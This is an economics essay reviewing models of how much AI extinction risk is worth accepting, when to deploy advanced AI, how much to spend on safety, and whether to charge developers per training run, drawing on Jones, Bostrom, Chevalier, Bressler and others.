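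The gap between Jones's results and Growiec and Prettner's is largest at γ = 2. With 10% growth, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner's is 0.0009%. Their discount rates differ slightly, but nearly all of the gap comes from how they value life. Jones chooses the utility function to fit the VSL. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, which they interpret as subsistence. Their results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American consuming $40,000 a year, the minimum is less than a dollar a year.

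If life is worth living on a dollar a year, then a year of life at $40,000 is worth about 430 years of consumption with γ = 1.5, which implies a VSL of roughly $700 million. With γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Using Jones's value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's central case, while keeping growth, discounting and γ the same, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on a VSL about 70 times the official one, and no evidence about how people treat risk supports a figure that high.

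They also use log utility to estimate what people would pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Log utility implies a VSL of about $17 million, which is within the health department's range. Even so, the planner would give up about 70% of consumption every year forever, and in most cases more. The figure is 87.5% in the central case with log utility, compared with 37.5% for the same risk in the worked example with γ = 2.

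Most of this difference comes from growth. People in the worked example were protecting the life they have now, while here they are protecting a future in which consumption grows by 30% a year, and they pay out of that growing income. At that rate, consumption rises eightfold in seven years, so someone who permanently gives up seven-eighths of it (87.5%) is always about seven years behind where they would have been, which is a modest sacrifice for removing a 10% chance of death. In the first year, though, an American would have to live on $5,000, so the 87.5% figure doesn't show how much a government could collect today.

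Growiec and Prettner are more persuasive about who decides. They expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies would take the gamble on everyone's behalf, and that these people may be unusually tolerant of risk or feel forced by competitors to go ahead. They also argue, on evolutionary grounds, that people can risk their own lives partly because others will go on having children. After extinction there would be no one left to do so, so humanity as a whole should be more cautious about extinction than its members are about their own deaths.

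### Passing through a dangerous period

All of these cutoffs compare AI with a world that has no extinction risk of its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this comparison is misleading. If the danger in any year depends on that year's technology, the total risk depends on how dangerous each level of technology is and how long the world stays there. If a dangerous stage carries a yearly risk of 0.2% and lasts 50 years, the chance of not surviving it is about 9.5%. Moving through it twice as fast reduces the chance to about 4.9%. Staying there forever makes a catastrophe certain eventually, because the yearly risk never goes away. They give the example of a shock that returned the world to 1924, which might make it safer for a time but would force it to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

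The argument works only if the danger eventually falls. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend it by arguing that safety is a luxury, which a society spends more on as it gets richer because it has more to lose and misses the money less. In their second model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous, but if γ is high enough, the yearly risk rises at first and then falls as spending on protection grows. Aschenbrenner's earlier draft also allowed for an outcome in which technology becomes dangerous faster than research can make it safe, and no policy prevents a catastrophe.

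The effect of faster growth on extinction risk depends heavily on whether safety measures speed up along with dangerous technology. Suppose only the technology accelerates, while safety measures improve at a fixed pace because laws and institutions take a fixed time to develop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of this kind in which acceleration lowers the probability of long-term survival from well above zero to zero. Rapid AI progress could easily resemble this example, unless AI speeds up safety research and the work of governments as much as everything else.

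The argument for speed also depends on where the risk comes from. If each new system is an experiment with its own risk of disaster, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. Avoiding the most advanced experiments is then safer than hurrying through them. Jones's one-time risk is of this type, so the argument for speed does not apply to it. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a reason not to stop all technology, but only a weak reason to speed up a single technology whose risk comes from developing the next system.

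*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes a reader who suspected that speeding up growth would not be worthwhile if the world is still fairly safe and the peak in risk ahead is high. This is wrong in the formal model, because civilisation has to cross the peak eventually, but it can be right for people alive today. If the peak would arrive in 60 years at the normal pace and in 30 at double speed, most people who are now 50 would live to face it only at double speed. A calculation based on the VSL can therefore favour delay even where a longer view favours speed.

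Even a small existing risk of extinction would raise Jones's cutoffs. If the yearly risk without AI is 0.1% and successful AI removes it, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, about as much as if AI cut mortality by a tenth. Growiec and Prettner doubt that the existing risk is nearly as large as the risk from AI. They estimate that humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons reduce this by perhaps a factor of ten to a hundred.

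### When to go ahead

A cutoff is a rule for choosing between adopting AI now and never adopting it. In practice, a third option is to wait until AI is safer. Jones acknowledges this and suggests that the cutoff applies once waiting no longer lowers the risk.

In the second model, with γ = 2 and no medical benefits, AI makes the future about 5% more valuable, and each year of delay loses 4% of that gain, or about 0.2% of the future's value. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points a year. If AI would also halve mortality, the break-even reduction is about 0.65 points a year. For someone who starts from the AI researchers' 5% estimate, a year of safety work would have to remove only a small fraction of the risk to justify the delay.

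Waiting can also help by revealing how large the risk is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%. The average of 5% is just above the cutoff, so a planner who had to decide now would refuse. A planner who could learn the answer by waiting ten years would adopt AI if it proved safe, and would still keep two-thirds of the gain. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this kind of problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which, in Jones's summary, shows that delay can be the best policy when some of the harm is irreversible. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes their result as a case for gradual adoption when the harms are uncertain and the people who adopt the technology do not bear all of them. Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, which strengthens the argument for learning first. But some of the danger may become visible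 only in systems that are already dangerous, which weakens the argument.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In this model, the best time to deploy AGI is when the proportional rate of safety progress has fallen to the level of the risk from other sources. Selfish actors should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques may lead them to deploy sooner, which would offset some of the safety gain.

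The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers much larger medical benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, old age. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then increase life expectancy if the extinction risk were below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

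This calculation counts years of life for people now alive and uses neither money nor the VSL. It gives a year in the fourteenth century of someone's life the same weight as next year. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the 97% to about 44%. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, which suggests that most would want better odds than simple counting implies.

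The more useful results concern delay. Bostrom's tables give the best waiting time for different starting risks, here with a 3% discount rate:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | 7.5 months |
| 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |

The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. Without discounting, waiting is worthwhile from a starting risk of 20% only if a year removes about two percentage points, ten times the break-even reduction in Jones's model without medical benefits. The threshold is higher because about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay and misses a life of 1,400 years. Someone who doubts the 1,400-year figure should therefore wait longer than the table suggests. The same applies to anyone who expects safer, specialised AI to produce good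 anti-ageing treatments first, since Bostrom finds that a large fall in ordinary mortality makes much longer delays worthwhile.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first fully capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to build these systems quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. The old, the sick and the poor would want earlier deployment than the young and comfortable.

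Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom denies that the analysis alone implies a policy. Nobody controls the timing, and the paper lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes. It also leaves out future generations. For anyone who gives them weight, a delay that means more deaths now but lowers the extinction risk looks far better than it does in the table.

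All the timing models depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this rate as the central unknown. The paper considers an 18-month sprint to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control if nothing slows it down. That probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has also proposed limiting each leading company to an existential risk of about 1% a month. Under the rule in Jones's first model, a risk of 1% a month would be worth taking only if consumption grew by more than 70% a year.

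Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit of about that size and a delay of no more than a year. The most dangerous system would exceed the limit by a factor of about 57, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. One plan is for a company to put all its computing power into safety first, then follow its original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips to follow that path, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety or for customers.

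If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to achieve both of its promised results, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, at a cost of 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan reports these figures separately, without converting risk into money. If losing control meant extinction, the reduction in risk would be worth that cost at almost any VSL. But the remaining 8% risk exceeds Jones's cutoff of 4.9% for γ = 2, so a planner using Jones's model would not proceed even on the slower schedule, unless AI also made people live longer.

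## How much spending on AI safety the figures would justify

Even if companies will build advanced AI whatever the models imply, there is still the question of how much to spend on making it safer. Jones addresses this question in a 2025 paper on AI's existential risk, now a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). In the main calculation, which counts only the danger to people already alive, Jones finds that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion, in most scenarios.

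### The condition for spending

People in the model divide their income y between consumption and safety spending x. The spending lowers the extinction risk δ(x), which they face once, at the end of the period. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where V is the utility of the rest of their lives and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending a little more costs them u′(c) in consumption now and gains them −δ′(x)βV in better odds of surviving. At the best level of spending the two are equal, which rearranges to

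s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption.

For a rough answer, Jones picks a low number for each of three terms. Effectiveness is 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The risk is 1%. The remaining life of a typical American is worth 180 years of consumption, the only one of the three numbers that comes from data on how people behave. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

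### The calibrated results

The full model also needs a curve for how the risk falls as spending grows. In the baseline case, only half of the 1% risk is removable. A year's GDP removes half of that part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. After people have spent n years' worth of GDP,

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ.

The danger comes after ten years, so Jones uses the lower VSL of $7.5 million. With discounting at 1% a year, that is about 120 years of consumption. Jones sets γ at 2.

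The model's answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Case | Share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
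| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can reduce the amount that is justified. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, people reach a lower risk with less money. The last row adds a future generation as large as today's population. Jones values each of those lives at twice a 40-year-old's remaining life, which triples the loss from extinction.

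Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and only 13% of the runs justified no spending.

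### When it is best to spend nothing

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Dividing either ξ or the removable share by five brings it down to 0.6, and the best policy is then to spend nothing.

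But the T in this condition seems to be a mistake. Spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk, and eliminating all of it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the spending buys safety worth about 0.3 of a year's GDP, less than a third of its cost. Spreading the payments over ten years doesn't make them more worthwhile. The model appears to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times as valuable as the VSL implies.

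A check in dollars gives the same result. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. In the introduction, Jones values avoiding the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, so in the baseline people pay more than that to remove a third of it.

Without the extra T, the justified spending is zero in the baseline case and rises above zero only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At the AI researchers' median of 5%, it is 8.3% of GDP a year. Roughly five in six simulations would justify no spending, instead of one in three. The 1.8% in the rough case becomes a share of a single year's GDP, or about $50 billion a year if spread over a decade.

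### What the money would have to achieve

Spending a lot on safety can be justified without the model. At a VSL of $10 million, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to Americans. Spending $100 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 34,000, or 0.003 percentage points. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. Spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would cost about $2.9 trillion and would have to remove nearly a tenth of a 1% risk to be worthwhile. On Jones's baseline curve, it would remove about a thirtieth of that risk.

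The estimated benefit is proportional to both the VSL and the amount of risk the spending removes, so if the VSL is half as large, the spending has to remove twice as much risk to be worthwhile. Decades of wage studies support the VSL, which is probably right to within a factor of three or four, but no one has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. Jones's baseline is a guess about the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, an amount far outside anyone's experience.

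The guess matters most for small budgets. Jones's curve implies that the first $1 billion would lower a 1% risk by only about 1 in 8 million, less than half the reduction needed to justify the spending. The effect is so small because the curve spreads the benefits smoothly over tens of trillions of dollars. Like most research, safety research probably has some cheap, valuable projects that would be funded first. If so, the first few billion dollars could be well worth spending, even though 16% of GDP would not be.

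Other models also have to assume how effective safety work is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI company that divides its computing power among making its systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In this model, shifting computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. These reductions are large compared with the loss of service to customers, but they depend on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces danger.

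It is also unclear what the money would buy. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. He does not expect that to happen because AI is worth too much. Lashkari argues in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. To the extent that they are right, the main cost of safety is slower growth, and models of the tradeoff between growth and extinction are a better guide to that cost than a research budget is.

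### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones also argues for large spending by comparing AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so Jones suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile.

Jones grants that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones had used the VSL to estimate that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. The actual loss of 4% was a seventh of that estimate.

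A more basic problem is that the 0.3% measures the deaths that happened despite the sacrifice, when the comparison should use the deaths that the sacrifice prevented. At current incomes, 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If staying at home and closing businesses lowered the average person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the implied VSL is $3.4 million. With a reduction of 0.3 points, it is $1.1 million. The pandemic could therefore support a much lower figure than Jones's.

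People also had a more direct reason to act in 2020, because avoiding restaurants immediately reduced their own risk, and they could see on the news what they were avoiding. Staying at home does not reduce a person's risk of extinction from AI. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, since the United States already spends an estimated 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it. Climate change is a better precedent for a long campaign against a shared danger, although climate trends are more predictable than trends in AI.

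### What spending on asteroid defence implies

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, looks at what governments pay to prevent a disaster that really could kill everyone. NASA has been working seriously on deflecting asteroids since 2015, and in 2022 it changed the course of a harmless one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier works out the value of an American life that would make sense of the cost:

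- An asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation hits about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city hits about once in 20,000 years, with a 2% chance of landing on the United States. Together they give a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million.
- Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million.
- For 340 million Americans, the reduction saves about 4,100 lives on average.
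- The programme cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, but European estimates of the VSL are also about half as large, so Europe does no better relative to the VSL. Other countries spend almost nothing.

The estimate is rough, as Chevalier says. It treats a strike on one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving out the smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million. If the protection lasts 30 years instead of ten, the figure falls to $250,000, not counting upkeep.

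A low cost per life can also mean that the money was well spent. As with bicycle helmets, the price paid is only a minimum, and the United States might have paid far more than $0.75 million per life if necessary. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming constant returns, meaning that each further billion would have saved as many lives as the last. In that case, a country that valued its citizens' lives at $7.5 million each should have kept spending. If the next billion would have saved far fewer lives, the true figure is higher, but Chevalier still thinks spending is probably low by the standard of the VSL.

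Chevalier considers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, contrary to the sum-of-lives assumption. Or they may care a lot about extinction but judge very small probabilities badly, so politicians feel no pressure to act. A 2023 Pew survey fits the second explanation better, since 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all.

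Countries may also be leaving others to pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. This explains why most governments spend nothing, but it explains less about the United States, which pays for most of the work and could hardly have expected another country to do so. Chevalier's calculation also counts only American lives, so national self-interest alone should have led to more spending. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse with AI, because a country that holds back gives up profits and its rivals may respond by taking greater risks.

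### Whether actual spending can refute the standard

Jones's benchmark is what people should spend, given how much they value their own safety. Chevalier, whose figure describes what governments actually spent, accepts that the benchmark could be right even though governments fall far short of it. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh gives several reasons to expect such a shortfall. Future people can't vote, and each country benefits from what others spend. Companies earn more from making a technology powerful than from making it safe, and a government that prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to. These problems would keep spending low even if every voter had a VSL of $10 million.

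Low spending is therefore weak evidence against the VSL. A roofer who accepts extra pay for extra danger weighs their own money against their own safety and bears the consequences, whereas no one made that kind of choice about NASA's budget. Still, economists who take wages as evidence of what people value can't ignore other behaviour just because it doesn't fit their estimates. If the asteroid budget doesn't count because governments choose badly, then the 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19 shouldn't count in Jones's favour either, at least for the part that came from government orders.

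Jones's standard would be weakened if people mind extinction less than the VSL implies, but budgets can't show whether this or another explanation is right. A survey could provide better evidence by asking people what they would pay to remove a small risk that only they die, and what they would pay to remove the same risk that everyone dies, including them. Chevalier's result is more useful as a forecast. It suggests that a government following its past habits would spend perhaps a tenth of what the VSL supports, even on a risk it understood well.

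### Cheaper ways to save lives

Another objection is that the same money could save far more people elsewhere. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an online summary of Jones's paper, said that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. That is a two-thousandth of the $10 million value of a statistical life. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was not trying to find the best use of a charitable dollar. The paper applies the US government's usual test to the risk facing US citizens, so that policymakers will recognise the argument.

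The reply is fair but incomplete, because the comparison also confuses the most that Americans would pay to save a life, $10 million on average, with what it costs to save one. A safety programme may save lives for much less. Suppose $1 billion of research lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. That saves 3,400 Americans on average, at about $294,000 each, or 83,000 people worldwide, at $12,000 each. To match the charities' $5,000 per life, counting people worldwide, the research would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 40,000. Whether AI safety saves lives for less than malaria nets therefore depends on how effective it is and whose lives count. Counting future people as well strengthens the case for AI safety.

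Charities that save lives for $5,000 each could not absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year at that cost. Governments also don't hold domestic safety rules to a limit of $5,000 per life saved, which would rule out requiring airbags.

The economist Justin Wolfers uses airbags as his main example when explaining Jones's argument to a wider public. He published *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* on 23 September 2026 and summarised it in *Behind Every Number is a Person* (2026). Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives, a benefit of $50 billion at $10 million per life. Wolfers applies the same logic to AI and cites Jones's 1% of GDP, more than $300 billion a year, as a conservative figure for spending on AI safety.

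The logic is sound, but it relies on knowing how many lives the spending saves, which is known for airbags but not for AI safety. Researchers can count crash deaths with and without airbags, so they know that each life saved costs about $1.2 million. The 1% also comes from the model with the extra factor of T, so it is less conservative than Wolfers suggests.

A follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), considers whether safety rules could cause the huge US investment in AI to fail. Wolfers is comfortable with that possibility, arguing that the investment amounts to a year or two of economic growth while the stakes run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so a loss of a few trillion is too small to matter. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, and those of everyone alive $83 quadrillion. But the value of a safety rule depends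 on how much it lowers the risk. A rule that lowered it from 1% to 0.99% would be worth $340 billion to Americans, which would not justify losing trillions. Lowering it to 0.9% would be worth $3.4 trillion, which might justify the loss.

### Current spending

Total spending on AI safety is uncertain, partly because companies rarely publish what they spend. Impatient_Longtermist cites an estimate of just over $100 million worldwide in 2024. Charitable funding has grown quickly since then. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the grant-making group Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that the total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and SFF $20 million to $40 million. If Longview keeps up its pace, these three funders will give nearly $500 million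 in 2026, though some of that may be counted twice.

AI companies may well spend more than the charities. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion a year on research computing would spend $600 million of it on safety. The figure depends on what the company counts as safety work, some of which also improves the product.

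In a January interview, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is probably true, even though the model's percentages are too high. Charitable spending of $500 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the extinction risk to Americans by about 1 in 7 million. A budget of $10 billion a year would have to lower it by 1 in 340,000. If the risk is 1%, that means removing about 0.03% of it, which safety research could do even if it fell well short of its advocates' hopes. Spending several percent of GDP would be justified only if the risk were much higher than 1% or there were good evidence that the money would reduce it.

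## Charging developers for the risk they add

A government could charge AI companies for the risk they create instead of spending public money on safety. A company that trains a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while nearly all of the added risk of death falls on people with no connection to the company. Economists call such a cost an externality, and their usual remedy is to charge whoever causes it an amount equal to the harm. Andrew Leigh describes extinction risk in these terms in his University of Tasmania lecture, which the Australian Treasury published. He says companies do too little to prevent it because society gains far more from prevention than any one company does. Leigh proposes no particular charge. The most developed method for setting one comes from climate policy.

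### One more tonne of carbon

The social cost of an activity is the money value of all the harm that one more unit of it does to other people. To find it for carbon dioxide, economists run a model that links the economy to the climate, with and without an extra tonne of emissions in a given year. The extra tonne makes later years slightly warmer, and the model converts that warming into losses such as poorer harvests, storm damage and higher air-conditioning bills. Economists then discount each year's losses to their value today and add them up. A tax per tonne equal to that total gives companies a reason to cut emissions wherever cutting costs less than the harm avoided.

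US agencies have used these figures since 2008, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) shows how much they have changed. In 2010 the Obama administration put the cost of a tonne emitted in 2030 at $50. The EPA used $1 to $8 in a 2019 rule under the first Trump administration, then published $140 to $380 in 2023 under Biden. Much of the gap comes from whose harm is counted and how heavily future harm is discounted, choices that climate science can't settle. The 2019 figures counted only harm inside the United States and discounted it at 3% or 7% a year, while the 2023 figures counted harm everywhere and used rates of 1.5% to 2.5%.

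Until recently, deaths hardly featured in these totals. They made up less than 5% of the damage in the 2016 version of DICE, the climate model that Nordhaus created. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added them using published projections of deaths from heat and cold. The calculation is

deaths per tonne = sum over years of (extra warming from the tonne) × (rise in the death rate per degree) × (deaths expected anyway).

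If emissions continue on the model's baseline path, a tonne emitted in 2020 causes 0.000226 extra deaths by 2100. That is one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about as much as 3.5 Americans emit in their lifetimes. Including these deaths raises the social cost of a tonne from $37 to $258. The estimate ranges from −$69 to $545, and it could be negative because milder winters might save more people than hotter summers kill.

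Multiplying the deaths per tonne by a VSL of $10 million would give $2,260, about ten times the $221 that deaths add to the social cost in Bressler's model. Bressler's figure is lower partly because most of the deaths come late in the century, so discounting reduces their value. Bressler also values a year of life at four times average world consumption, or about $48,000. At 16 times consumption, which is closer to the American value of a life-year, the social cost is $789.

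Bressler gives every life the same value wherever the person lives. A 2019 study by the Climate Impact Lab valued lost years of life, with higher values for richer regions, and put the cost of the deaths at $38 a tonne. When the group valued all lives equally, the estimate rose to $149.

The federal government no longer has an official social cost of carbon. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that President Trump withdrew the existing estimates in January 2025 and that new guidance in May revoked a value of $190 a tonne. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Jeffrey Clark (2025) told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He said they should not do so even where courts require them to quantify emissions, because he considers the uncertainties "too great".

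The effect was visible in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the agency expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055 and gave the climate harm no dollar value. Its four scenarios ran from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion. At $190 a tonne, the extra emissions would do roughly $1.6 trillion of harm, enough to turn all four into net costs. Some states still use the measure. Virginia's governor included language on it in a new energy plan, as Pope (2026) reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

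### A charge for one training run

For AI, the unit is one more training run instead of one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and the damage is added extinction risk instead of warming. The harm equals that risk times the number of people exposed times the VSL, as for any other risk to a whole population. It needs little discounting if the danger would arrive within a few years.

Suppose that a run adds one in a million to the probability that everyone dies. To convert the charge into a price for computing, suppose also that the run takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and that each chip performs 10¹⁵ of them a second. The run then needs about 280 million hours of chip time. All three numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured how much risk a run adds.

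| Whose lives count | Charge for the run | Charge per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $3.4 billion | $12 |
| Everyone, with the VSL in proportion to income | $13 billion | $47 |
| Everyone, at the US VSL | $83 billion | $300 |

If a chip-hour rents for $3, the computing for this run costs about $830 million, and the largest charge is 100 times that. A charge at the US VSL would equal the computing cost if the run added only 1 in 100 million to the risk.

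A company that expected the model to earn more than $83 billion could pay the charge and still train it, and on the logic of social cost it should. Releasing the model would carry a separate charge. Training creates the danger that a system escapes its developer's control before anyone else has used it, while release lets outsiders misuse it. At each step, the developer should pay only for the risk that step adds.

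Bressler recommends publishing the deaths per tonne alongside the dollar figure, so that people who disagree about discounting or the value of a life can apply their own numbers. A regulator that priced AI risk should likewise publish the added probability of catastrophe alongside the charge, because a single estimate of risk leads to charges in the table that differ by a factor of 24, depending only on whose lives count and at what value.

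### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A flat charge per chip-hour would not track risk well, because the harm from an hour of computing depends on its use. The hour might go into a weather forecast or into a system that can design viruses, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a car or a cement works. Methods also improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and a charge that was right one year would be too low the next.

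The charge has to reflect the risk added by one more unit of computing. Dividing the total risk from AI by all the computing the industry uses gives only the average risk per unit. The two can differ greatly even for carbon. In Bressler's central projection, warming causes around 100,000 extra deaths a year at any level up to 2°C, but more than four million a year at 4°C. The harm from one more tonne therefore depends heavily on how much everyone else emits, and it falls from $258 to $158 if the world follows the model's best policy. Nobody knows how the risk from AI rises with computing, and the first thousand large runs might add almost nothing while the next one adds a great deal.

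Charging for what a model can do would be better than charging for the computing behind it. Evaluators could estimate, for each route to catastrophe they can think of, the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would take it. Multiplying the two chances for each route and adding the results would give a lower bound on the risk, because it leaves out routes that nobody has imagined. This method also requires far more precision than current tests offer. If an evaluator can't distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million, the right charge could be either $83 billion or $8.3 billion.

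Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, concludes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a tax suits carbon but legal liability suits AI. It is fairly clear how much a tonne of carbon contributes to the danger, but almost impossible to trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is hard to work out how much one company's decisions add to the risk, but if a system causes harm, investigators can probably find out whose it was.

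Competition makes the added risk even harder to assign. Suppose two companies have equivalent models ready, and releasing either would raise the extinction risk by one in a million. Once one model is out, releasing the other adds no risk. If both companies plan to release, each can truthfully argue that its own release makes no difference because its rival is going ahead anyway, so neither pays. If both are holding back, the first to release would owe $83 billion. A charge on added risk could therefore lead both companies to wait, or let both release without paying. Splitting the $83 billion between them would discourage both from releasing, but each would be paying for risk that its own decision did not add.

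The charges can also total more than the risk is worth. If the danger comes from the race itself, because each company cuts corners to keep up, then either company could remove it by dropping out. Each company's decision to stay in therefore adds the full one-in-a-million risk, and each is charged $83 billion. This gives each company the right incentive, but it collects $166 billion for a risk worth $83 billion.

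Some of a developer's effects on rivals are too indirect for any charge to cover. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model whose details help Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then feels pressure to hurry and releases something harmful. Meta's decision added to the risk, but no court would hold Meta liable.

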